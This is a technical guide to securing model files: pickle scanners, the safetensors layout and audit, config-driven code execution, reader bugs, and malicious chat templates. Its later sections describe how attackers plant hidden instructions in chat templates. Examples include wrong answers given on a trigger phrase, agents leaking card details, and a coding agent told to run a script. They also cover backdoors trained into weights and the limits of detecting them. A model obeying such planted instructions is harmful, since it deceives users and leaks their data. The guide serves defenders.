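*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a classifier that ignores function names. It calculates each opcode's share of the instructions in a file. For example, if 20 of a file's 1,000 instructions are REDUCE, the share for REDUCE is 2%. The classifier learns which combinations of shares are typical of malicious files.

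The training data consisted of 648 benign and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. On test files from the same collection, the best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files and flagged 3.1% of the benign ones. On Kellas and colleagues' files, the same classifier caught 93.0% of the malicious files but flagged 39.2% of the benign ones. PickleScan did better, catching 97.2% of the malicious files and flagging 7.5% of the benign ones. SafePickle's abstract compares the classifier's result on these files with PickleBall's lower one but not with PickleScan's higher one.

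The classifier caught all nine files built to evade scanners, and it takes less than a millisecond per file, so it could be a useful second opinion on files that other scanners can't read. However, Ohayon and colleagues haven't released their code, and they leave testing it against attackers who adapt to the classifier for future work.

In the two studies, scanners' false-alarm rates also varied widely between tests. PickleScan flagged 7.5% of the benign files in Kellas and colleagues' collection, 28.7% of those in the DITTO benchmark and all of those in SafePickle's own collection. ModelScan flagged 4.9% in the DITTO study and 100% in both SafePickle tests, a gap so large that the two groups may have interpreted its output differently. A team should run a scanner on models it already uses before relying on any published rate.

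### Why false alarms matter when malware is rare

Suppose a company checks 1,000 pickle files, of which one is malicious. A scanner with a 25% false-alarm rate flags about 250 harmless files as well as the malicious one. At ten minutes per file, reviewing them takes about 42 hours, and a reviewer who has just cleared 100 harmless files may well clear the malicious one too. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the scanner flags about seven harmless files and the malicious one, which take about 80 minutes to review.

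A scanner's alarms are more likely to be correct on a benchmark than in practice, because benchmarks contain a much higher share of malicious files. About one in 11 files in the DITTO benchmark is malicious, and roughly a quarter of PickleScan's alarms there were correct. In the company's case, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

Hugging Face's results show the same problem. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and found that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog has an interest in this result because it sells a competing scanner, but Qin and colleagues also found that all 21 files they examined were harmless.

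The example team opens perhaps two pickle files a year. Even with a 25% false-positive rate, it would have to investigate one false alarm every two years, so it can use a cautious scanner and take every alarm seriously. An organisation that imports thousands of files needs a more precise scanner or a policy of refusing pickle files.

### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face scans the files in a repository at each commit. For pickle files, it displays the imported names and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. Qin and colleagues collected the scan results for the 9,544 pickle files in their survey.

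| Label | Files | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% | The scan found only names that it treats as harmless |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% | Apparently, the file imports a name that is on neither list |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | The scan found a name that it treats as dangerous |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% | The file has no usable scan result |

All 21 files labeled unsafe were benign, and most were fine-tuned Ultralytics models that used `getattr`. The researchers also found nothing malicious in the 685 files without a valid result. A file without a label has not necessarily passed, though. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing label can mean that the file is waiting for a scan, a scan is still running or the scan failed.

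Some organisations use these labels to block downloads automatically. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule that rejects any Hugging Face model unless its scan is complete and the result is "SAFE". Applied file by file, such a rule would reject 38.8% of the files in the table. That is reasonable if most models are also available as safetensors, but developers who depend on the rejected files will want exceptions.

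Hugging Face also displays results from outside scanners, which can disagree because they use different criteria. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, treats any code execution as unsafe, whatever its purpose, while JFrog's scanner tries to determine what the code does. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but these figures don't show how many of the models were malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* states that some models marked dangerous on Hugging Face are harmless and some malicious ones are not marked.

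Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), which combines many antivirus engines. General antivirus software has performed poorly on pickle files. Cisco says that ClamAV, its free antivirus engine, can now detect these risks in `.pt` and `.pkl` files, but in the SafePickle tests it caught only 3.8% of the malicious files in one collection and 26.8% in the other. VirusTotal caught 7.7% in both, but the researchers looked up only the files' hashes, which could match only files that VirusTotal had already scanned.

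### What to do with the result

The example team scans a file on the intake machine, which has no credentials:

```
picklescan --path /intake/model/tagger.pt
```

PickleScan returns 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails, according to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. An automated check has to stop on both 1 and 2, because stopping only on 1 would let through every file that the scanner couldn't read.

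If PickleScan flags the file, the team takes these steps:

1. Nobody loads the file. The developer records its hash, the scanner's version and the name that caused the alarm.
2. The developer checks whether anyone has already loaded the file. If so, the team treats that machine and every key on it as compromised until it knows more.
3. The developer lists the instructions with Python's `pickletools`, which doesn't run them, and finds out how the file uses the flagged name.
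4. If the file runs a command, executes text as code or opens a connection, the team rejects it and reports it to Hugging Face.
5. If the use looks legitimate, a second developer checks it, and the team then loads the file once in isolation.
6. If the developers can't agree on what the instructions do, the team rejects the file.

When a scan fails, the developer compares the file's hash with the one on the hub, in case the download was incomplete. The developer then tries the latest version of the scanner, followed by a second scanner. If neither can read the file, the team treats it as flagged. Of the 18 files that PickleScan couldn't read in the DITTO benchmark, seven were malicious, a much higher share than in the benchmark as a whole.

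If the file passes the scan, the team still opens it with `weights_only=True`, because scanners can miss malicious code. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face in 2025, and the scanners there didn't flag it. JFrog found a model that ran malicious code when loaded, though Hugging Face had marked it safe. The team records the scan result with the file's hash and the scanner's version. It rescans stored pickle files after each scanner update, because the new version may detect an attack that the old one missed.

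## Saving and converting weights to safetensors

If the example team converts its weights to safetensors, it can delete the pickle file and no longer has to rescan it or control how people open it. Hugging Face released the format in 2022 so that people could share weights without sharing code. The loader still has to parse a file that a stranger may have written, so its safety depends on the format's simple layout and on strict checks.

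### The layout, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *safetensors* specification divides a file into three parts. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header as a whole number, with the least significant byte first. The header, written in JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and offsets (where its data begin and end). The rest of the file is raw numbers.

Suppose a file holds one 2 by 2 tensor named `w`, with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 stored as 32-bit numbers. Its header is:

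```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

Four numbers of 4 bytes each take up 16 bytes, so the data run from offset 0 to offset 16. The header is 57 characters long, but the library's source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, adds spaces until the length is a multiple of 8. Here it adds seven, making the header 64 bytes. With the 8-byte length in front and the 16 bytes of data behind, the file is 88 bytes.

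| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00`, which is 64, the length of the padded header |
| 8 to 64 | The 57 characters of the header |
| 65 to 71 | Seven spaces |
| 72 to 87 | `00 00 80 3F`, `00 00 00 40`, `00 00 40 40`, `00 00 80 40`: the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The offsets count from the start of the data, so offset 0 in the header means byte 72 of the file.

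A safetensors file for a model with 7 billion parameters contains a few hundred tensors, so its header is only tens of kilobytes long. A program can use the header to list the tensors or fetch one of them without reading all 14 GB. This also makes loading faster. Hugging Face reports that safetensors cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, on eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds.

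### What the loader checks

The loader checks the header against the file before it hands over any tensor, and stops with an error if a check fails.

| Check | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes | Exhaust the machine's memory with an enormous header |
| The header ends inside the file | Make the program read past the end of the file |
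| The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ends | Hide data in a gap, or make tensors overlap |
| Each tensor's length matches its shape and number type | Make the program read outside the tensor's data |
| The size calculation does not overflow | Declare a huge tensor that appears to need no data |
| The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends | Attach a second file after the weights, or cut the data short to crash the program |

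Overlapping tensors are dangerous because they let a small file take up a lot of memory when loaded. A header could list 1,000 tensors that all point to the same gigabyte of data, and a program that loaded each one separately would need a terabyte of memory.

The overflow check catches tensor shapes whose element count is too large for a 64-bit integer. For example, a tensor with two dimensions of 4,294,967,296 has 2^64 elements, one more than the largest unsigned 64-bit integer. Without the check, the multiplication would wrap around to zero, and the header could then pass the length check even if the file held no data for that tensor.

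The specification also requires the header to begin with `{`, but the check for this is commented out in the official library. This matters little for security, since the header must still be valid JSON, but a stricter program could reject a file that the official library accepts.

### The 2023 audit

Earlier versions of the library lacked some of these checks. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to review the code, and two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings.

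| Severity | Number | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | |
| Medium | 3 | No check of the data's length against the file's; possible overflow in size calculations; too few tests with malicious input |
| Low | 3 | No check when a program requests part of a tensor; ambiguous JSON rules; Python dependencies without minimum versions |
| Informational | 3 | Zero-sized tensors; a possible crash while saving; no check for values such as infinity |
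| Undetermined | 1 | A conversion script that opened pickle files without restriction |

The most important finding was that the library did not check whether the last tensor ended at the end of the file, although it did check that each tensor followed the previous one. Anyone could therefore append another file to a safetensors file, and it would still load. If the appended file was a ZIP archive, the result was also a valid ZIP file, because that format allows other data in front, and security researchers call a file that is valid in more than one format a polyglot.

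An attacker could use a polyglot to make different programs load different models from the same file. For example, a reviewer might open the file as safetensors and find a harmless model, while a production system opens it as a Keras file and loads a backdoored one. The consultants' own report was a polyglot, readable as both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four other polyglots.

Hugging Face changed the library to reject any file with extra data at the end, and Dahlgren and colleagues confirmed the fix on 26 April 2023. The current source code still has the check. For the 88-byte example, the check adds 8, 64 and 16 and compares the total with the length of the file. If someone appends a single byte, the file is longer than the total and doesn't load.

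The consultants counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, although the fix for the conversion script was only a warning and a request for confirmation. Hugging Face also tried to ban zero-sized tensors, but reversed the change because PyTorch produces models that contain them.

Hugging Face didn't adopt every recommendation. The consultants wanted each file to begin with an identifying signature and a version number, which would make polyglots harder to build, and they wanted a later version of the format to replace JSON. The format still has no signature and still uses JSON. A header that lists the same tensor name twice is a risk because Python's own JSON reader keeps the second entry and a popular Go reader keeps the first, so two programs could load different weights from one file. The specification now forbids duplicate names but includes a warning that some readers may not enforce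 this, so the team checks and loads its files with the official library.

### Converting a pickle file

The team's name-finding model, `tagger.pt`, contains a table of tensors and a list of words. The team converts it once, in the offline virtual machine where it opens untrusted pickle files:

```
import json, torch
from safetensors.torch import load_file, save_file

saved = torch.load("/in/tagger.pt", weights_only=False,
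                   map_location="cpu")
tensors = {k: v.contiguous() for k, v in saved["state_dict"].items()}
save_file(tensors, "/out/tagger.safetensors")
with open("/out/vocab.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(saved["vocab"].words, f)

def raw(t):
    return t.reshape(-1).view(torch.uint8)

copy = load_file("/out/tagger.safetensors")
assert copy.keys() == tensors.keys()
for k, v in tensors.items():
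    assert copy[k].dtype == v.dtype and copy[k].shape == v.shape
    assert torch.equal(raw(copy[k]), raw(v))
```

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Open the pickle file in isolation, with the restricted loader if it accepts the file.
2. Extract the tensors, and save anything else the model needs as plain data. Here the word list goes into a JSON file.
3. Decide what to do with tensors that share memory.
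4. Save the tensors, reload them and compare every one. The script compares raw bytes because a "not a number" value never counts as equal to itself, so an ordinary comparison could report a false difference.
5. Run the old and new versions of the model on the same sentences, still in isolation, and compare the results.
6. Record the hashes of the original and the new files.
7. Delete the original from every machine and storage bucket.

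The third step is necessary because many language models use one tensor for two purposes. The table that turns words into numbers at the start may also turn numbers back into words at the end. In PyTorch, the tensor then has two names that refer to the same memory. Safetensors doesn't allow overlapping data, so `save_file` stops with an error when it finds two names sharing memory.

When two layers share a table of weights, the developer can store two copies of it or only one. Storing two is simple but makes the file larger. For a table with 32,000 entries of 4,096 numbers, the second copy adds 262 MB at two bytes per number. The copies can also end up with different values if someone trains the model further. With one copy, the program that loads the model has to connect the second name to it again. If it doesn't, the output layer may start with random values and the model will produce nonsense.

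The comparison in step 4 catches mistakes, but an attacker could defeat it because malicious code in the pickle file runs in the same process and could replace the comparison function. If the restricted loader accepts the file, the developer can use that loader to repeat the comparison in a fresh process. If the loader rejects the file, a separate script may be able to compare the raw numbers without executing any pickle instructions, since PyTorch saves an uncompressed archive by default. This is easiest when each tensor has its own file in the archive.

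### How an attacker could have hijacked Hugging Face's converter

Hugging Face offers an online service that converts PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone can enter the name of any public repository. The service then opens the repository's `pytorch_model.bin`, makes a safetensors copy and submits a pull request to add it, which the owner can accept or reject.

In February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed that the conversion service itself was vulnerable. According to its *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the service ran the script that the auditors had criticised a year earlier and opened each model with an unrestricted `torch.load`. The script's warning was meant for people at a command line, so it did not protect the automated service.

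HiddenLayer submitted a model that contained code to a safetensors converter. The converter was supposed to reject a result whose size differed from the original's by more than 1%, but the model's code ran first and replaced the size check with a function that never raised an error. The code then contacted an outside server from the live service.

The service's container also held the access token for SFconvertbot, the official account that proposed the converted files. With that token, an attacker could have proposed altered weights to any repository under a name that owners trusted. HiddenLayer showed on a copy of the service that changes to the running program lasted after a page refresh. An attacker could therefore have altered models that other people submitted later, or stolen the tokens of users converting private models.

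The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) described the hijacking as hypothetical. That is fair for the token theft, which HiddenLayer chose not to attempt, but HiddenLayer had shown that its code could run on the live service and send data out. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering with the popular Google model it used as an example. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and nobody seems to have checked them all.

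An altered model from a hijacked converter would still be a valid safetensors file. It couldn't run code on the user's machine, but it could contain a backdoor. The example team therefore checks who added the safetensors files to the repository when it imports a model. If the bot added them, the team treats them as a third party's conversion and compares them with the publisher's original in an isolated environment.

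### Checkpoints for resuming training

Safetensors can't store Python objects, functions or a model's design. Its header can hold metadata, but only as pairs of text strings. Published models therefore keep their settings in `config.json` and their tokeniser, which splits text into units, in files such as `tokenizer.json`. The code that runs the model comes from a library such as Transformers.

A checkpoint for resuming training needs more than the weights. It also needs the state of the optimiser (the training algorithm), such as Adam's running averages, along with the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. If the program restores only the weights, training continues, but the optimiser starts without its history and the program may repeat or skip examples.

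NVIDIA's *Checkpointing with Hugging Face Models*, which covers its NeMo RL training library, warns that checkpoints in Hugging Face's format leave out the optimiser state. It recommends using PyTorch's distributed format during training and Hugging Face's at the end. This is convenient, but PyTorch's distributed format has traditionally kept its index in a pickle file called `.metadata`, and pickle files can execute code when loaded. That risk remains whenever a job restarts automatically from a checkpoint, so a team that uses the format should find out how its version of PyTorch opens the file.

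Nearly everything in a checkpoint is a tensor, though, and safetensors can hold tensors of any kind. The example team saves each checkpoint as data-only files:

| File | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | Weights | 14 GB |
| `optimizer.safetensors` | Adam's two running averages for every parameter | 56 GB |
| `random.safetensors` | States of PyTorch's random-number generators, as bytes | A few kB |
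| `state.json` | Step number, learning rate, position in the data, and the state of Python's own generator | A few kB |

The team has to write and maintain the code that saves and restores these files. Each average needs a name that identifies its parameter, such as `exp_avg.layers.0.weight`. The team tests the code by stopping a short run, resuming it, and comparing the training loss with that of an uninterrupted run. The two losses should agree closely, although some GPU operations give slightly different results each time.

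A team that keeps PyTorch's ordinary format should leave the restricted loader on. With either format, the job should check each file against a hash stored outside the bucket before resuming training, because even safetensors doesn't prevent someone from replacing the weights.

### Models split across several files

Publishers usually split a large model into several files, called shards, with names such as `model-00001-of-00003.safetensors`. An index file, `model.safetensors.index.json`, records which shard contains each tensor. The safetensors loader checks each shard separately, so it can't detect that someone has replaced a shard with another valid one. The team therefore needs a hash of every shard and of the index.

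Training on several GPUs can also create shards, because each training process saves the part of the model it has when no single GPU holds the whole model. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) writes at least one file per process, so a job on the team's eight GPUs would normally produce eight or more files. It can also redistribute the parts on loading, so a team can resume training on a different number of GPUs.

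PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to Distributed Checkpoint. At first this worked poorly for models divided among processes because, as PyTorch explained in June 2025, the safetensors header lacks some of the information Distributed Checkpoint needs about the parts. PyTorch can now merge the parts into ordinary safetensors files after saving. Merging can fail on some storage systems, such as the one described in VeOmni's *HDFS FUSE Patch for DCP Consolidation*, which doesn't support the kind of file access PyTorch uses. A team should test saving and merging on its real storage before a long run.

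### Why publishers keep their pickle files

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were created before safetensors and still active in 2024. Of the 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7% merged a pull request from the conversion service, so few owners had converted their models by hand. In 98.7% of the converted repositories, the old PyTorch files remained, so a user or program could still open the pickle version.

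The researchers also collected about 43,600 of the service's pull requests across the hub. Owners had merged 13.9% of them and left 83.5% open. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. An open pull request doesn't mean the owner objected, since strangers can request conversions and many owners may never have looked at them.

Only 27 pull requests had at least two comments from human developers, and their comments give some idea of the owners' reasons. Many wanted to verify the new file first. Some reported files that were corrupt, failed to load or performed worse than the original, and one developer questioned whether the format was useful. Another liked safetensors because it loaded faster, and cared less about security.

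Casey and colleagues suggest that saving in safetensors may itself damage some models. Their evidence is weak, because it consists of developers' complaints and the study didn't compare any weights. Since the format stores the numbers unchanged, errors in conversion or loading code, such as a shared tensor that the program fails to reconnect, are a more likely explanation. Comparing every tensor with the original and then testing the model's output would distinguish the two explanations.

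### Who controls the format, and whether PyTorch saves in it

Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, on 8 April 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, repository and governance. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work. The format didn't change, so existing files load as before. The main benefit for users is that no single company can now decide the format's future.

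Hugging Face also said that it was working with the PyTorch team to make safetensors available as a way of saving models within PyTorch. PyTorch has since added support for loading safetensors files, but not for saving them. From version 2.13, released in July 2026, `torch.load` can open these files without a separate library, although PyTorch (2026) labels the feature unstable.

`torch.save` apparently still uses pickle by default, as the summary of version 2.15 in PyTorch's *Announcements*, dated 28 October 2026, mentions no change. Developers who want safetensors files have to call `save_file` or set up Distributed Checkpoint to write them.

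The command `torch.save(state, "model.safetensors")` creates a pickle-based archive, because the file extension doesn't determine the format. The example team opens its weights with `load_file` from the safetensors library, which rejects such a file, whereas `torch.load` can open both formats.

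## What a data-only model file can still carry

Once the example team loads only safetensors files, opening the weights no longer runs functions chosen by a stranger. An attacker can still reach the team through the settings stored with the weights, the template that formats conversations, or a bug in the program that reads the file. The weights can also contain harmful behaviour that the model learned in training.

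### Settings that turn into function calls

Before a library can load weights, it needs the model's design, such as the number of layers. Most libraries read this from a settings file as plain numbers and text. Some also let the settings name the Python class to create, which makes it easier to support many designs. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries in which this feature let a model's settings run any code.

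All three passed the settings to `instantiate()`, a function in Meta's configuration library Hydra. It reads a name from a field called `_target_`, imports whatever has that name, and calls it with arguments from the same settings. The libraries' developers expected the field to name their own classes, but `instantiate()` accepts any Python function. These settings are a harmless demonstration:

```
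{"_target_": "builtins.exec", "_args_": ["print('hello')"]}
```

Python's `exec` function runs text as code, so the library prints "hello" while loading the model. This has the same effect as the pickle file described earlier, but a pickle scanner finds nothing because there is no pickle. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off doesn't prevent this either, since the vulnerable call is in the installed library and needs no Python file from the repository.

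| Library | Publisher | Where an attacker could put the call | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | `model_config.yaml`, in the same archive as the weights | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | `config.json`, next to a safetensors file | 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | `config.json`, or the header of the safetensors file itself | June 2025 |

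In FlexTok's case, the safetensors loader worked correctly. It returned the header text, which FlexTok then turned into a function call.

Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025. However, more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format in January 2026. Unit 42 also identified about a hundred Python libraries used by Hugging Face models, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Many of those libraries probably use it safely, but nobody seems to have checked them all.

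Hydra's developers responded with a blocklist of dangerous function names, which Unit 42 found easy to evade. For example, the name `enum.bltns.eval` leads to Python's `eval` function but isn't covered by the list. NVIDIA's fix for NeMo is better because it requires the name to start with an approved package, then imports the object and checks where it actually comes from. The name `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` passes the first check but fails the second, because it leads to the operating system's command function. An auditor can search a team's installed libraries for `instantiate(` and look for a check like NeMo's before each call.

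### Bugs in the program that reads the file

People usually open GGUF files with llama.cpp, a C++ program that runs language models on ordinary computers, or with an application built on it. A C++ program reserves a block of memory for the data it reads, and the language doesn't automatically stop it from writing past the end of that block. The memory beyond may hold information that controls what the program does next, such as the address of a function. An attacker who can overwrite that information may be able to run code, even though the file contained only data. Often the program crashes instead, because modern operating systems make such attacks difficult.

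NVD's *CVE-2026-27940*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how a crafted GGUF file could make llama.cpp's size calculation wrap around to a small number. The program then reserved too little memory and wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the reserved space. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file after a July 2025 report, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), but had missed some places. Another flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), made an enormous tensor appear to need only about 4 MB. Build b8146 of llama.cpp contains the fixes for all three.

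More bugs probably remain. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists six more suspected flaws from an automated audit in May, but the severity ratings are the auditor's own and the advisory shows no confirmation from llama.cpp's developers. Hugging Face wrote the core of its safetensors library in Rust, a language that normally stops a program from writing outside its memory, so a similar mistake there would more likely cause an error than enable an attack.

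ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, can keep a large model's weights in separate files, which it identifies by path. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026), the ONNX library tried to keep these paths inside the model's folder but followed symbolic links, which are entries that point to files elsewhere. A model package with such a link could make the library read a private key as if it were weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) rates a related flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Saving a model was also unsafe because an attacker who could plant a link in the output folder could make the library add data to any file the user could change, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026). Version 1.21.0 fixes all three flaws.

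The team therefore installs security fixes for these programs without the usual delay, and first opens a new file in its temporary container.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A chat program holds a list of messages, but a language model continues a single piece of text, so a chat template joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each. The text usually begins with a system message, which contains the operator's instructions and which developers train models to prioritize. Templates are small programs, mostly written in Jinja2, that run before every reply. A GGUF file contains its template. For a safetensors model, the template is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

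An attacker can add a few lines to a template that insert another instruction into the system message whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. Without the phrase, the template produces the same text as the original. The user never sees the added instruction. Some programs once let templates run Python code, and their developers fixed this by restricting what a template can do. Those restrictions don't stop a template from adding text, because that is what templates are for.

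Pillar Security (2025) reported this attack in July and warned that a hub page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. *BadTemplate* (2026) demonstrated it with a template stored alongside the tokeniser, so the attack doesn't depend on GGUF.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured the effect on 18 models. Their template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever a question included "please answer precisely". On 500 factual questions per model, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy barely changed when they used the phrase with a clean template or the altered template without the phrase. In another test, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address. Models did so in 90% of answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in an HTML comment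 and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so without the trigger.

The models were working as intended, since they followed an instruction in the system message. Models that follow instructions better may therefore be more vulnerable. Fogel and colleagues found such a correlation but don't claim to have shown its cause.

The attack is more serious when the model can use tools. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the attacker succeeded in 69% of attempts with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Attacks on Qwen usually failed because the model ran out of space while reasoning or focused on the user's task, so its lower figure isn't evidence of better security. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' test server in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally.

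Defences against malicious instructions in emails and web pages mostly failed, because the template adds its text outside the content they filter. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

### The malicious models of November 2026

Attackers were using the method by late 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the security project Malspark's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. On 26 November, Malspark found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The number of victims is unknown, since one person can download a file several times. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) also reports that loading the files did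 nothing by itself, so a download did not necessarily lead to an infection.

Three of the models came from an account called `timdedid`. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction that told a coding agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the agent had command-line access.

The other two came from an account called `Mir2k` and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows remote-control program attached after its last tensor. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who copied that command into PowerShell would start the hidden program. Someone who had pinned a revision from before that date would still have had the hidden program, but not the command.

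llama.cpp and similar programs ignored the attached program because a GGUF header lists where each tensor begins and ends. They read only those ranges and have no need to look at the rest of the file. The safetensors loader's length check would have caught the attached program, but not the malicious template.

A scanner that looks for known programs can easily miss such an attachment. One of the `Mir2k` files had about half a megabyte of filler at the end, and the other held the program in compressed form. Checking the file's length is more reliable. If the tensor data start at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 14,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 14,006,000,000 bytes long, apart from a few bytes of padding. A file 11 million bytes longer than that would need an explanation. Malspark's free tool, `gguf-radar`, checks the length and can rebuild the file without the extra data.

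Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when they had been downloaded 2,807 times, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it is a minimum because, as Fogel and colleagues point out, an attacker can avoid pattern-based scanners by encoding the trigger phrase or splitting the condition across several parts of the template. Hugging Face's own scans did not flag the researchers' test model.

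Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a template line by line with the original publisher's version. A reader could easily miss fewer than ten new lines among hundreds, but they stand out in a comparison. This method also raises false alarms, because many organisations change templates for good reasons. A company with many models could instead approve templates by hash. The list would be manageable, since Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 different templates in April 2026.

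The example team makes its own GGUF file from `base-7b` and has already read the publisher's template. It saves that template separately and tells llama.cpp to use it in place of the one in the file:

```
llama-server -m base-7b.gguf --jinja \
  --chat-template-file base-7b.jinja
```

### Behaviour that the weights have learned

An attacker can create a backdoor in a model's weights by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Format checks, malware scans and hashes can't reveal the backdoor, because it consists of ordinary numbers that were there before anyone hashed the file. Nobody can yet read billions of weights and work out everything the model will do.

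Researchers therefore look for side effects of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner in February that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce text memorised in training, picks out suspicious phrases, and measures how the model responds to each. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on them.

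The method is weaker when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first step on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test other ways of finding triggers. Methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke bad behaviour found general jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but never found the planted trigger. Trying candidates one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. An auditor could test every token in a model's vocabulary as a one-token trigger, but with 24,000 tokens there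 are more than 300 quadrillion possible four-token phrases.

Other detectors examine a model's weights or internal activity, and they can have trouble recognising clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models correctly but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none for use. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two clean models because their developers had trained them at a lower learning rate. A correction removed these false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. However, the detector needs clean models for comparison, and a team that downloads one model from a hub may not have any.

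Some harmful training has no trigger. An attacker could teach a coding model to write insecure code in ordinary situations. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger is useless in such cases.

An alarm from one of these tools is a good reason to investigate a model, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe. The example team relies more on choosing a known publisher and limiting what the model can do. Its name-finding model can only label words, so a backdoor could make it miss names but couldn't delete files. A coding agent with a command line could do much more damage, so the team runs it without storage keys and requires a person to approve its commands.

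### Five formats compared

The table also includes Keras, a library whose files can store custom Python functions as part of a model's design. In a 2024 investigation of Hugging Face, Keras files made up about 5% of the flagged models and PyTorch files made up the rest, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. The table omits learned backdoors because weights in any of these formats can contain them.

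| Format | Can loading it run code? | What else an attacker can use | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Permitted functions, if the restricted loader is on | Is there a safetensors copy? If not, use the restricted loader or an isolated machine |
| Safetensors | No, unless a library turns its settings into calls | Text in the header; separate settings and chat template | How the library uses the settings; the template |
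| GGUF | Not by design, but a bug in the reader may allow it | Chat template; data after the last tensor | llama.cpp b8146 or later; the template against the publisher's; the file's length |
| ONNX | Not by design | Paths and links to files outside the model's folder | ONNX 1.21.0 or later; every link in the package |
| Keras | Yes, in H5 files | Custom functions in the model's design | Is there a copy in a safer format? If not, load it in isolation |

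## Signing models and recording where they came from

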